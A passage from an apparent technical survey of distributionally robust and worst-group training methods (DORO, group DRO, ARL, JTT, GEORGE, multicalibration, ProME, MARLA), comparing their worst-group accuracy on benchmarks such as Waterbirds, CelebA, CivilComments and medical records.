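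In the two large experiments, the models had to recognise blond hair in CelebA (162,770 training photographs) and toxic comments in CivilComments (269,038 online comments). Each dataset had 16 groups, which combined eight attributes with the two possible labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
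|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped CVaR most, raising its worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 6 points and its average accuracy by 10. The gains for the chi-square ball were small compared with the variation between runs, and its average accuracy on CelebA fell. On COMPAS, DORO ignored the top fifth of losses in every batch to beat ERM's worst-group accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

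DORO also made training steadier, though not as steady as with ERM. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes through the data was 21 percentage points for CVaR, 17 for CVaR with DORO and 9 for ERM.

### When the trimmed fraction reaches the minority

The toy problem with mistyped values shows what happens as $\epsilon$ grows. The table applies DORO with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$.

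| Fraction ignored, $\epsilon$ | Data ignored at the solution | Guess | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | The errors | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8% | The errors and 70% of the minority | −0.35 | 0.43 | 1.82 |
| 10% | The errors and 90% of the minority | −0.78 | 0.05 | 3.16 |
| 11% | The errors and the whole minority | −1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

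Ignoring exactly the errors restores the fair guess of 0, and the guess stays there until $\epsilon$ passes about 6%. Above that, the minority's loss rises quickly. At 10% it exceeds ERM's 2.56, and at 11% the method ignores the minority completely.

The CelebA experiment was close to this range. Its smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training photographs, or 0.85% of the total, so a batch of 400 contained 3.4 of them on average. DORO dropped two images per batch at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and four at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 0.005 and then declined. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise, but accuracy could also have declined because DORO was dropping more blond men. An $\epsilon$ of 0.005 is more than half the smallest group's share, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that group. In CivilComments the smallest group made up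 0.37% of the training data, and the chosen $\epsilon$ was 1%.

The theory requires $\epsilon$ to be at least the true fraction of errors, which the developer does not know. Zhai and colleagues chose $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ and when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose the stopping point on CelebA by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy for CVaR with DORO fell from 72% to 45%, slightly below the 46% that ERM reached under the same rule. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR objective gave 40%, and choosing the one with the lowest DORO objective gave 41%. They call model selection without group labels a large open question.

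Evidence from models that predict how long patients will survive is more encouraging. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend the same idea to the Cox model, a standard method whose loss compares each patient with others still at risk. Patients have no separate losses to sort, so the algorithm alternates between raising the weights of patients who increase the overall loss and lowering the caps on weights that have reached their limit. For ordinary losses, the objective reduces to DORO with CVaR.

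The C-index is roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. In a simulation with an 8% minority and 2% outliers, the standard Cox model had a C-index of about 0.55 on the worse-served group. Worst-case training without trimming was unstable. Trimming 5% made it stable and raised the C-index to nearly 0.70, although 5% was more than twice the share of outliers. But the outliers were easy to find, because they followed a rule opposite to the majority's and twice as strong.

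On breast cancer data with artificial outliers, Kim and colleagues reached a worst-group C-index of 0.61 with a linear model, compared with 0.57 for chi-square DRO and 0.50 for a regularised Cox model. They tuned their method on the worst-off validation cases, without using group labels. On a second dataset, its advantage over chi-square DRO was 0.005, far smaller than the variation between runs.

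### Outliers that do not have high losses

DORO looks for outliers among the highest losses. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) likewise filters out observations that fit poorly during training. But corrupt data can fit well if they have already distorted the model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) shows that DORO can then fail at estimating a mean, even when $\alpha = 1$ and there is no minority to protect.

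In their example, the clean data have $d$ independent coordinates, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. All the outliers sit at one point, at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the true mean. When $d$ is large, nearly all the clean points are about that far away in different directions, so distance does not distinguish the outliers. With $d = 10{,}000$ and 5% outliers, the outliers can be at 100 on the first coordinate and 0 on the rest. The average of all the data is then about 5 on the first coordinate. The squared distance from this average is 9,025 for the outliers, while for the clean points it averages about 10,025 with a standard deviation of 142. DORO therefore drops 5% of the data, all of it clean. Its next estimate of the first coordinate is about 5.3, slightly worse than with no filter.

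The example does not contradict the theorem of Zhai and colleagues. The theorem applies to the exact minimiser, but their algorithm has not been proven to converge, and Li and colleagues call the algorithm a heuristic. The theorem's error bound also grows with the size of the loss, which is very large here, so the bound would allow an excess loss of about 4,600. The actual excess is 28.

Methods from robust statistics find these outliers by measuring the data's spread in every direction. The variance is about 476 along the first coordinate and roughly 1 along any other. Li and colleagues use an algorithm that finds the direction with the highest variance, reduces the weight of points far out along it, and repeats.

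They combine this with DRO by treating the two problems separately. They assume that an adversary replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, and that the clean distribution may then shift before the model is used. An earlier approach, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, instead builds the contamination into the uncertainty set. Li and colleagues prove that when there is no shift and no limit on the spread of the data, the tractable version of this earlier approach becomes CVaR, which gives outliers more weight.

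Their own guarantee covers shifts within a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$, which limits how far the inputs move on average. It applies to linear models with convex losses whose slope is at most $\zeta$, such as the absolute error and the logistic loss. For these, the worst-case loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] + \rho\,\zeta\,\|\theta\|$$

so the algorithm can minimise an average plus a penalty and never has to concentrate on the highest losses. With roughly $d/\epsilon$ examples, it comes within a constant times $\|\theta_\star\|\,\sigma_X\,\zeta\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the lowest worst-case loss, where $\theta_\star$ is the best model and $\sigma_X$ limits the inputs' standard deviation in any direction.

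This guarantee covers small movements of the data and does not bound the risk of a hidden group. The method could also down-weight a genuine group smaller than $\epsilon$ with unusual inputs, as if its data were corrupt. Li and colleagues leave to future research guarantees for other uncertainty sets, which would include CVaR and the chi-square ball.

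## Inferring the groups from errors or features

A high loss alone does not show whether someone belongs to a badly served group, had an unlucky outcome or has a wrong label. Several methods therefore look for a pattern in the errors or features, treat the people who fit it as a group, and train the model to perform well on that group. Researchers usually judge these methods by how close their results come to those of group DRO, which uses known group labels to minimise the worst-group risk.

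### Group DRO with known labels

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the algorithm that later work takes as its reference. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group $g$, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it measures the groups' losses $\ell_g$, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and moves the model to reduce the weighted loss:

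$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta)$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\gamma$ set the speed of the two updates. With $\eta = 0.01$ and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the second group's weight relative to the first grows by 1% a step, or 20-fold over 300 steps. If its loss falls below the first group's, its relative weight shrinks. An earlier algorithm instead picked the group with the highest loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version applies the update to small random batches and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule but replaces each group's loss with the worst case over small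 shifts in its data, in case the group's training data are unrepresentative.

The best-known test is Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built it by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a model can score well on average by using the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on Waterbirds and on the CelebA task of recognising blond hair.

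| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Under standard training, both methods fitted nearly every training image, which left group DRO almost no errors to reweight. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the paper's table shows a gain of 17 points, although its text reports no improvement. The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual size for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. A model trained with such a penalty cannot fit every image, so the objective determines which ones it fits. On Waterbirds, ERM then fitted 36% of the training images in its worst group, and group DRO fitted 98%.

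Accuracy on small groups was still lower for new images than for training images, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% for ERM, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Drawing equally from every group, a much simpler method, reached 88.0% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the simpler method's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%.

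### An adversary that can only use the features

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) replaces the group labels with a second model, the adversary, which sets the weight of each example. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train the two models in turn. The adversary computes a score $f(x, y)$ between 0 and 1 from a person's features and outcome, and adjusts the scores to raise the weighted loss. The classifier then adjusts its parameters to lower it. The weights are

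$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j, y_j)}$$

for $n$ training examples. The 1 in this formula keeps everybody in the training data. It also means that ARL minimises the sum of the ordinary average loss and the average loss under the adversary's reweighting, so it never gives the worst case all the weight.

The adversary's limited flexibility separates groups from scattered errors, as it did for the learned weights that Michel and colleagues tested. A linear adversary can raise the weights of everyone in one region of the data, but it cannot pick out isolated people on the other side of that region's boundary. Lahoti and colleagues call a group "computationally identifiable" if some function in a chosen family picks out exactly its members. A more flexible adversary can find finer groups but may also single out outliers. A linear adversary did best on their small datasets.

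Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC among the groups defined by race and sex. The DRO columns use the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, tuned either as they proposed or for the best overall AUC.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
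|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat DRO on all three datasets but did slightly worse than ERM on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this is because the outcomes in COMPAS are noisy and its features only weakly predict group membership. A linear model could predict race from the features and outcome with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These accuracies are hard to compare because always guessing the most common race can be highly accurate when that race makes up most of the data.

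Because the adversary receives outcomes as input, it can also raise weights for reasons unrelated to any group. If the model in the earlier lending example predicts repayment for everyone, it is wrong about the fifth of borrowers who default unpredictably. A linear adversary can then raise the weight of all defaulters, even though the model serves no group defined by the files worse than another. Similarly, on the Adult dataset, the adversary gave high weights to all of the 23% of people with high incomes, including those the classifier already got right. Wrong labels also distort its weights. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped outcomes at random, both ARL and DRO with $\alpha = 0.2$ performed worse, though DRO's performance fell much further once more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

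### Training again on the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) takes its signal directly from errors. The procedure of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, has three steps:

1. Train a model with ERM, but stop before it fits all the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model in which each of these examples counts several times and all others count once.

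Classifier A from the section on classification misclassifies 5% of the majority and 30% of a minority that makes up 20% of the population. The minority therefore accounts for 60% of the mistakes. If each mistake counts five times, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 31%, although nobody has identified its members.

Like JTT, CVaR gives more weight to badly fitted examples, but it chooses them again at every step, while JTT keeps the same list throughout. Compared with ERM, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16 points across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and lowered average accuracy by 4 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed three-quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Zhai and colleagues' result about fully fitted models applies to JTT's second round of training, so JTT also depends on regularisation or early stopping.

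The list of mistakes is misleading when many labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels in the example above are flipped at random and A makes the same predictions. Wrong labels then account for 32% of the apparent mistakes, and the minority's share of the apparent mistakes drops from 60% to 46%. Counting each mistake five times would increase the wrong labels' share of the training weight from 5% to 15%. The first round's length also matters, because too long a round leaves no mistakes to collect and too short a round leaves the model making mistakes on everyone.

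### Clustering what the model has learned

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called learned features, before it makes a prediction. GEORGE, the method of *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains a network with ERM, clusters the examples within each class by their features, and then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. The clusters can stand in for hidden groups because a network's features often differ between these groups, even when the training labels do not distinguish them.

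For every badly served subclass that the researchers checked, one cluster contained a large share of its members, and they made up more of that cluster than they would by chance. Many clusters also contained other examples, which weakens the protection. Suppose a hidden group has an error rate of 30% and makes up 40% of a cluster whose other members have an error rate of 5%. Group DRO then responds to the cluster's overall error rate of 15%. If the cluster contains the whole group, the group's error rate can be at most 15% divided by 0.4, or 37.5%.

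Splitting a group does less damage than mixing it with others, because if a group fills two clusters by itself, its risk is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the higher one. In a set of skin photographs, images without a coloured patch often fell into several clusters, and this subclass contained two distinct kinds of image. Clusters that are too small, however, give unreliable estimates of risk. Clustering fails if the network represents two accents identically, or if the clusters reflect background noise because it accounts for the largest differences between recordings.

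### Protecting every group that the features can describe

The developer can also specify a large collection $\mathcal{C}$ of possible groups, each defined by a function of the features, and seek a guarantee for all of them at once rather than guess a single set. For example, the collection might contain every group that a short decision tree can pick out.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2017, applies this idea to predicted probabilities. A predictor $f$ is multicalibrated with tolerance $\tau$ if

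$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y - v \mid f(X) = v,\; X \in S\,]\,\big| \le \tau$$

for every group $S$ in the collection and every predicted value $v$ that enough of its members receive. If the model predicts a 20% risk of default, about 20% of the people with that prediction must default in each group, including overlapping ones.

To reach this state, an algorithm looks for a group and a prediction that violate the condition, shifts the prediction for those people to match their average outcome, and repeats. If they make up a share $s$ of the population and the gap is $d$, the shift reduces the average squared error by $s d^2$. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most $1/(s d^2)$ shifts. With shares of at least 1% and gaps of at least 5 points, the limit is 40,000 shifts. Finding violations is the hard part, because a rich collection contains too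 many groups to check individually. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a 2019 method by Kim and colleagues has an auditor search a chosen class of functions for groups with high loss and then corrects the finished model.

Multi-group learning extends the idea to other losses. For a set of reference models $\mathcal{H}$, it seeks a predictor that satisfies

$$R_S(f) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_S(h) + \epsilon_S \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{C}$$

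where $\epsilon_S$ is an error that shrinks as the number of examples from group $S$ grows. The guarantee therefore limits each group's regret. It can hold even when no model in $\mathcal{H}$ suits everyone, because $f$ may use different models for different people. In the earlier regression example, with correct slopes of 1 and 3, a predictor that can recognise the two groups from their features uses both slopes and has no need for the compromise of 2.

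Adding groups to the collection requires little extra data. With 1,000 reference models, 1,000 groups and at least 1,000 examples from each group, a standard bound for losses between 0 and 1 puts every estimated risk within 0.094 of its true value in 95% of samples. With 10,000 groups, the margin is 0.100. Small groups are the greater problem, because each group's margin depends on how many examples it has.

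The guarantee covers only groups that can be defined by functions of the features, so it misses the borrowers with unrecorded irregular incomes from the earlier example. If 20% of all borrowers with a certain file default, but 35% of those with irregular incomes do, a prediction of 20% is perfectly calibrated for every group that the files can define but 15 percentage points too low for those with irregular incomes. Lahoti and colleagues note that related methods for intersecting groups assume that the model's inputs include protected features.

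Partial clues about group membership can still help if, as marginal DRO assumes, outcomes do not differ between groups once the features are known. The average prediction error in the hidden group then equals a weighted average of everyone's errors, with each person weighted by their probability of belonging to the group. A method that controls errors under such weightings protects the group without identifying any member.

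### Groups as parts of a mixture

Statisticians have long modelled populations as mixtures of hidden groups with different relationships between features and outcomes. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with worst-case training in a method called ROME. The method infers groups from sensitive attributes such as race and sex, while each group's prediction model can use only other features.

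The linear version estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group from their attributes and from how well each group's regression line fits their outcome. It then refits the lines using those probabilities as weights, repeats both steps, and finally combines the lines into a single predictor. In 100 simulations with four true groups, the worst group's mean squared error was 36.6 with a single regression and 32.6 with this version at its best setting. On real data, this version sometimes found nearly identical groups or failed to converge.

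The final step also differs from minimising worst-group risk because it maximises the lowest explained variance, which is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. In the regression example with slopes of 1 and 3 and an input variance of 1, a slope of $b$ reduces a group's squared error by $2bs - b^2$, where $s$ is the group's correct slope. The smaller of the two reductions is largest at $b = 1$. If the uncertainty set allows any mixture of the two groups, the method therefore gives the majority's slope, and the minority's avoidable squared error is 4. That error is 3.24 with ordinary least squares and 1 with the minimax slope.

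The neural version trains several prediction networks and a "gating" network that sets how much each contributes to a person's prediction. Training minimises a weighted sum of the average loss (95%) and the highest loss among the inferred groups (5%). The table shows the highest mean squared error among several groups that the researchers defined for evaluation. The fairness baselines cannot use sensitive attributes as prediction inputs.

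| Dataset | Ordinary network with all attributes | Best fairness baseline | Best neural ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.8184 | 0.8269 | 0.8127 |
| Communities and crime | 0.0285 | 0.0298 | 0.0271 |
| American Community Survey | 0.0046 | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |

ROME's error was 2% to 11% lower than the best fairness baseline's, but much of this advantage may come from using the sensitive attributes. Compared with an ordinary network that had the same information, ROME's gain was 0.7% on the law school data and 5% on the crime data, and it did slightly worse on the survey data. The gating network needs the attributes both in training and for every new prediction, so a lender that is not allowed to ask applicants about race could not use race this way.

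### Why pooled data cannot identify a stable feature

In Waterbirds, a bird's shape indicates its type on any background, but how well the background predicts the type depends on where the photographs come from. Invariant learning tries to use only relationships that stay the same across "environments", such as hospitals or regions. When nobody has recorded the environments, some methods try to infer them from the data.

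Inputs and outcomes alone are not enough to identify which features are stable across environments. Suppose that features A and B each match a yes-or-no outcome 75% of the time, independently of each other once the outcome is known. A might match it 75% of the time in each of two equally large environments, while B matches it 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other, or the roles of A and B might be reversed. Both possibilities produce exactly the same pooled data, so no algorithm can tell from those data which feature is stable.

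The argument assumes that the algorithm sees only pooled inputs and outcomes, and that nothing is known in advance about which features are likely to be stable. *ZIN* (2022) drops the first assumption by using auxiliary information about each example, such as the time or place of collection. A function of this information divides the data softly into environments. Training looks for the division that makes the predictor look least stable, and for a predictor that stays stable under that division. *ZIN* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for success in a fairly general setting. In the example with A and B, the auxiliary information must separate the cases where B is reliable from those where it is not, and must leave A equally reliable in every environment. Dividing the data by whether A matches the outcome would violate the second requirement, because A would then always be right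 in one environment and never in the other.

JTT and GEORGE avoid the problem by dropping the second assumption. They rely on the network learning the misleading feature first, or at least representing it clearly. This seems to happen on Waterbirds, but a network that learned the birds' shapes first would make its early mistakes on other images, perhaps the blurred ones. The impossibility result also doesn't affect the CVaR bound, because the bound covers every large enough group without identifying any of them.

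*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of assumption explicit. The method trains a network briefly with ERM, then averages the learned features of each class to get a prototype. It scores each training example by how much closer it is to its own class's prototype than to the other's. Examples below the median score form one environment and the rest form another. Further training lowers the average risk and penalises differences between the environments. Wang and colleagues prove that the low-scoring half contains all the examples that contradict the misleading feature, if the network has learned that feature and the remaining variation is small enough.

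But half of the data is a very rough approximation of a small group. The 56 images of waterbirds on land would make up at most 2.3% of the low-scoring half. Wang and colleagues' theorem bounds a true group's error rate by the worst environment's error rate plus the distance between the group's distribution and the environment's, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. The probability that an image shows a waterbird on land is 1 in the group and at most 0.023 in the environment, so the distance is at least 0.977 and the bound is almost useless for this group.

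ProME nevertheless reached 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average across the three, 87.0%, was 3.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The Waterbirds result depends largely on a later step, which refits the network's last layer on validation data with group labels. Before this step, four versions of the method had worst-group accuracies between 69% and 81%. Afterwards, all four were between 90.3% and 91.6%, including one with no penalty for differences between environments.

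### When a group is missing from the list

Group labels are often incomplete. A hospital may record age and sex but not the trait that makes a model fail. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that group DRO on the listed groups does not control the risk of an omitted one. In the toy problem where 90% of people have the value −1 and 10% have +1, if the developer lists only the majority, group DRO gives a guess of −1 and the minority's loss is 4, compared with 3.24 under ERM.

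Their general result is that any population with at least two groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ERM is already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution for them gives the omitted group a higher risk than ERM does. The main step of the proof is that ERM has the lowest average risk, so any model whose group risks differ from ERM's must be worse than ERM for at least one group. If group DRO on the full list of groups produces different group risks from ERM, the group it makes worse off is the one to omit. The theorem does not show that every omission does harm, or how much harm an omission does.

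In simulations by Gourabathina and colleagues with one to four listed groups, omitting a group did considerable harm. With two listed groups and an omitted group a fifth the size of each, accuracy on the omitted group was 82% under ERM and 42% under group DRO. But the researchers had given the omitted group misleading features that worked in the opposite direction from those of the listed groups, and their group DRO assigned it no weight. A developer could instead treat everyone outside the listed groups as one more group, which this experiment did not try.

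Incomplete lists did better in the same paper's tests on real data. On CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues gave group DRO the labels for one identity at a time (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim). The worst accuracy over all identity groups was then 63% to 67%, compared with 48% for ERM. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, labels for race or gender alone raised the worst accuracy over combinations of the two from 42% to 70%. Some omitted groups may still have lost accuracy, but none fell below the accuracy of ERM's worst group.

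Their own method, MARLA, needs no list. It gives more weight to held-out examples for which an ERM model assigned the correct answer a low probability, and finds the few directions in the learned features along which these examples vary most. It then corrects the model's scores along those directions only. This restriction has a similar purpose to ARL's simple adversary, since a few directions cannot fit many unrelated errors. In a synthetic test, choosing the directions in which all the data varied most did not help, because these mostly reflected the majority and irrelevant variation. A clustering method could fail in the same way. MARLA depends on the ERM model's probabilities, so wrong labels and poor calibration can make it choose the wrong directions.

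### Group labels used for tuning

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. Someone using JTT must decide when to stop training the first model and how many times to count each example it misclassifies. Average accuracy is a poor guide to these choices because protecting a minority group usually lowers it. Liu and colleagues therefore pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels, and they call those labels essential.

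Gourabathina and colleagues tested choosing settings without group labels. They used accuracy on the worst class (for example, blond or not blond), which requires only the ordinary training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with this rule and then with settings chosen using all the group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
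| ERM | 69.1, 69.1 | 57.6, 57.6 | 63.2, 63.2 | 66.4, 69.5 |
| CVaR | 75.5, 75.5 | 60.2, 62.2 | 62.9, 68.7 | 48.2, 63.0 |
| JTT | 71.2, 86.7 | 48.3, 81.1 | 51.0, 69.3 | 65.1, 72.6 |
| MARLA | 90.1, 90.7 | 82.8, 85.0 | 71.6, 72.9 | 69.7, 69.6 |

Without group labels, JTT did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. This comparison exaggerates the effect of tuning by an unknown amount, because JTT's higher figures come from its original paper and the lower ones from a new implementation. However, Zhai and colleagues saw a similar drop within a single set of experiments when they used average accuracy to decide when to stop training DORO. The worst-class rule is a weak substitute on CelebA because most blond people in the dataset are women, so a model can recognise blond hair well in general while failing on blond men.

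MARLA depended much less on group labels. When tuned without them, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within a point of the best on the other two. On records of heart patients, where ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%, MARLA reached 94.2% and JTT only 67.2%. Even when tuned with labels, JTT reached only 90.2%, so a method that infers groups can lower worst-group accuracy where ordinary training works well.

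Other evidence suggests that tuning without group labels is possible. Lahoti and colleagues chose ARL's settings by overall AUC and still improved results for the worst group on two of three datasets. Wang and colleagues list published results for XRM, which infers groups and uses no group labels, even for validation. XRM combined with group DRO averaged 83.1% worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.4% for group DRO with the true group labels.

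A small labelled validation set gives a developer only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy on each group. If the true accuracy on a group is 75% and the set contains 50 of its members, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6 points. The setting that scores best out of many will then look better than it is. ProME also fits part of the model to the validation labels, so the number of labels matters more. When Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer on the Waterbirds training set, which has 56 examples of the smallest group, worst-group accuracy was 74%, compared with 92% when they used the validation set. On CelebA, whose smallest training group is much larger, the difference was 2 points.

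## Tests on real groups

To test whether a method protects hidden groups, researchers can train it without group labels and then use the labels to measure each group's error. The result often depends on whether they also used the labels to tune the method, and on how well the ordinary model used for comparison performs.

### Hospital records with known groups

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, gave their methods the group labels, which makes the task easier than protecting hidden groups. They used the records of 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals and about 52,000 in two intensive-care databases. Depending on the task, the models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least a week or be readmitted within 30 days. The researchers grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex or age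 band, one attribute at a time.

The baseline was ERM on all patients, tuned for the lowest average loss. The alternatives were a separate model for each group, training batches with equal numbers from each group, tuning for the worst-off group, and five versions of group DRO. They rarely beat the baseline, whether on average, for the worst-off group or for any other group. Most of the exceptions in the main analysis, which predicted deaths at Stanford, were small improvements in calibration.

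One difficulty was deciding which group was worst off. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. The models used log loss, which is higher when a model gave less probability to what happened. A model that predicted each age band's death rate for everyone in it would have an average log loss of 0.04 for the younger band and 0.17 for the older one. Training to reduce the highest group loss would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients even if no model could predict their outcomes better.

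DRO across age bands raised the loss and the calibration error, particularly for younger patients. These increases were smallest in a version that first subtracts the loss due to each group's death rate, an adjustment similar to the regret adjustment in the section on noisy outcomes.

The study could have missed moderate gains for small groups. About 170 of the Stanford patients aged 18 to 29 died, so the test set, a quarter of the data, contained only about 43 of those deaths. The 95% interval for the baseline's AUC in this age group ran from 0.64 to 0.80. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that large datasets and flexible models may obscure benefits that would appear with less data. Still, if methods that used group labels rarely helped these groups, methods that have to infer the groups are unlikely to do better for the same patients.

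### Hidden groups in medical data

Gourabathina and colleagues tested label-free training on three medical datasets: GRACE (patients with acute coronary syndrome), MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). They scored the models on groups defined by combinations of age and sex in GRACE and of race and gender in the other two. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. MARLA, their own method, corrects an already trained model along the directions where its errors concentrate.

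| Dataset | ERM | CVaR, tuned without group labels | CVaR, tuned with group labels | MARLA, tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3 (95.1) | 88.7 (92.1) | 88.9 (93.5) | 94.2 (95.8) |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1 (80.0) | 38.3 (54.8) | 76.2 (80.0) | 78.2 (81.0) |
| CheXpert | 41.7 (88.6) | 50.2 (73.7) | 50.2 (73.7) | 75.3 (79.6) |

On MIMIC-IV, whether CVaR beat ERM depended on the tuning rule. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the worst class, CVaR did far worse than ERM, and its three runs varied widely. When they used group labels for tuning, CVaR beat ERM by 4 points without lowering the average. On GRACE, where ERM already performed well on every group, CVaR did worse than ERM under either rule.

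Knowing only some of the groups did not reliably help with tuning. On GRACE, CVaR had a worst-group accuracy of 48% when tuned with age groups alone, compared with 89% when tuned without group labels. The result varied by 11 points between runs, so unstable training may explain it more than the labels do.

The X-ray results suggest that retraining the classifier with balanced classes is a simpler remedy than worst-case training. This baseline, known as CRT, needs only the ordinary training labels. It raised worst-group accuracy from 42% to 75%, almost as high as MARLA's, though average accuracy fell by 9 points. Class imbalance therefore seems to have caused much of the disparity.

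### Toxic comments in WILDS

CivilComments, the set of online comments used in the DORO experiments, is also part of WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020 to test models on realistic changes in data. WILDS groups the comments by their toxicity label and the identities they mention, such as Muslim or female, not by who wrote or read them. In the benchmark's early results, ERM classified about 92% of comments correctly on average but only 56% in the worst group. Group DRO with some of the group labels raised worst-group accuracy to about 70% and lowered average accuracy by roughly 2 points.

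How much later label-free methods improve on ERM depends heavily on the ERM baseline. Gourabathina and colleagues report two ERM results from different parts of their study. One model had a worst-group accuracy of 63% and an average accuracy of 85%, and the other had 48% and 92%. The models were tuned by different rules, and the groups may have been defined differently. The 15-point gap between their worst-group accuracies is larger than the 8 points by which MARLA, the best label-free method, beat the stronger ERM model.

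When tuned without group labels, CVaR matched the stronger ERM model's worst-group accuracy of 63%, but its average accuracy was 4 points lower. When tuned with the labels for one identity at a time, it beat the weaker ERM model's worst-group accuracy by 8 to 9 points and had nearly the same average accuracy. Reporting only the second comparison would have made CVaR look much better.

CRT reached 68% in the worst group and 83% on average. MARLA reached 72% and 91%, so on this task it clearly did better than balancing the classes.

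### Tree ensembles on tabular data

Many practitioners use ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks for data in tables, such as census records. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared these ensembles with robustly trained networks on eight datasets of 1,000 to 499,350 people. The tasks included predicting income, diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. To score the models, they split each dataset into four groups using two yes-or-no attributes, usually race and sex.

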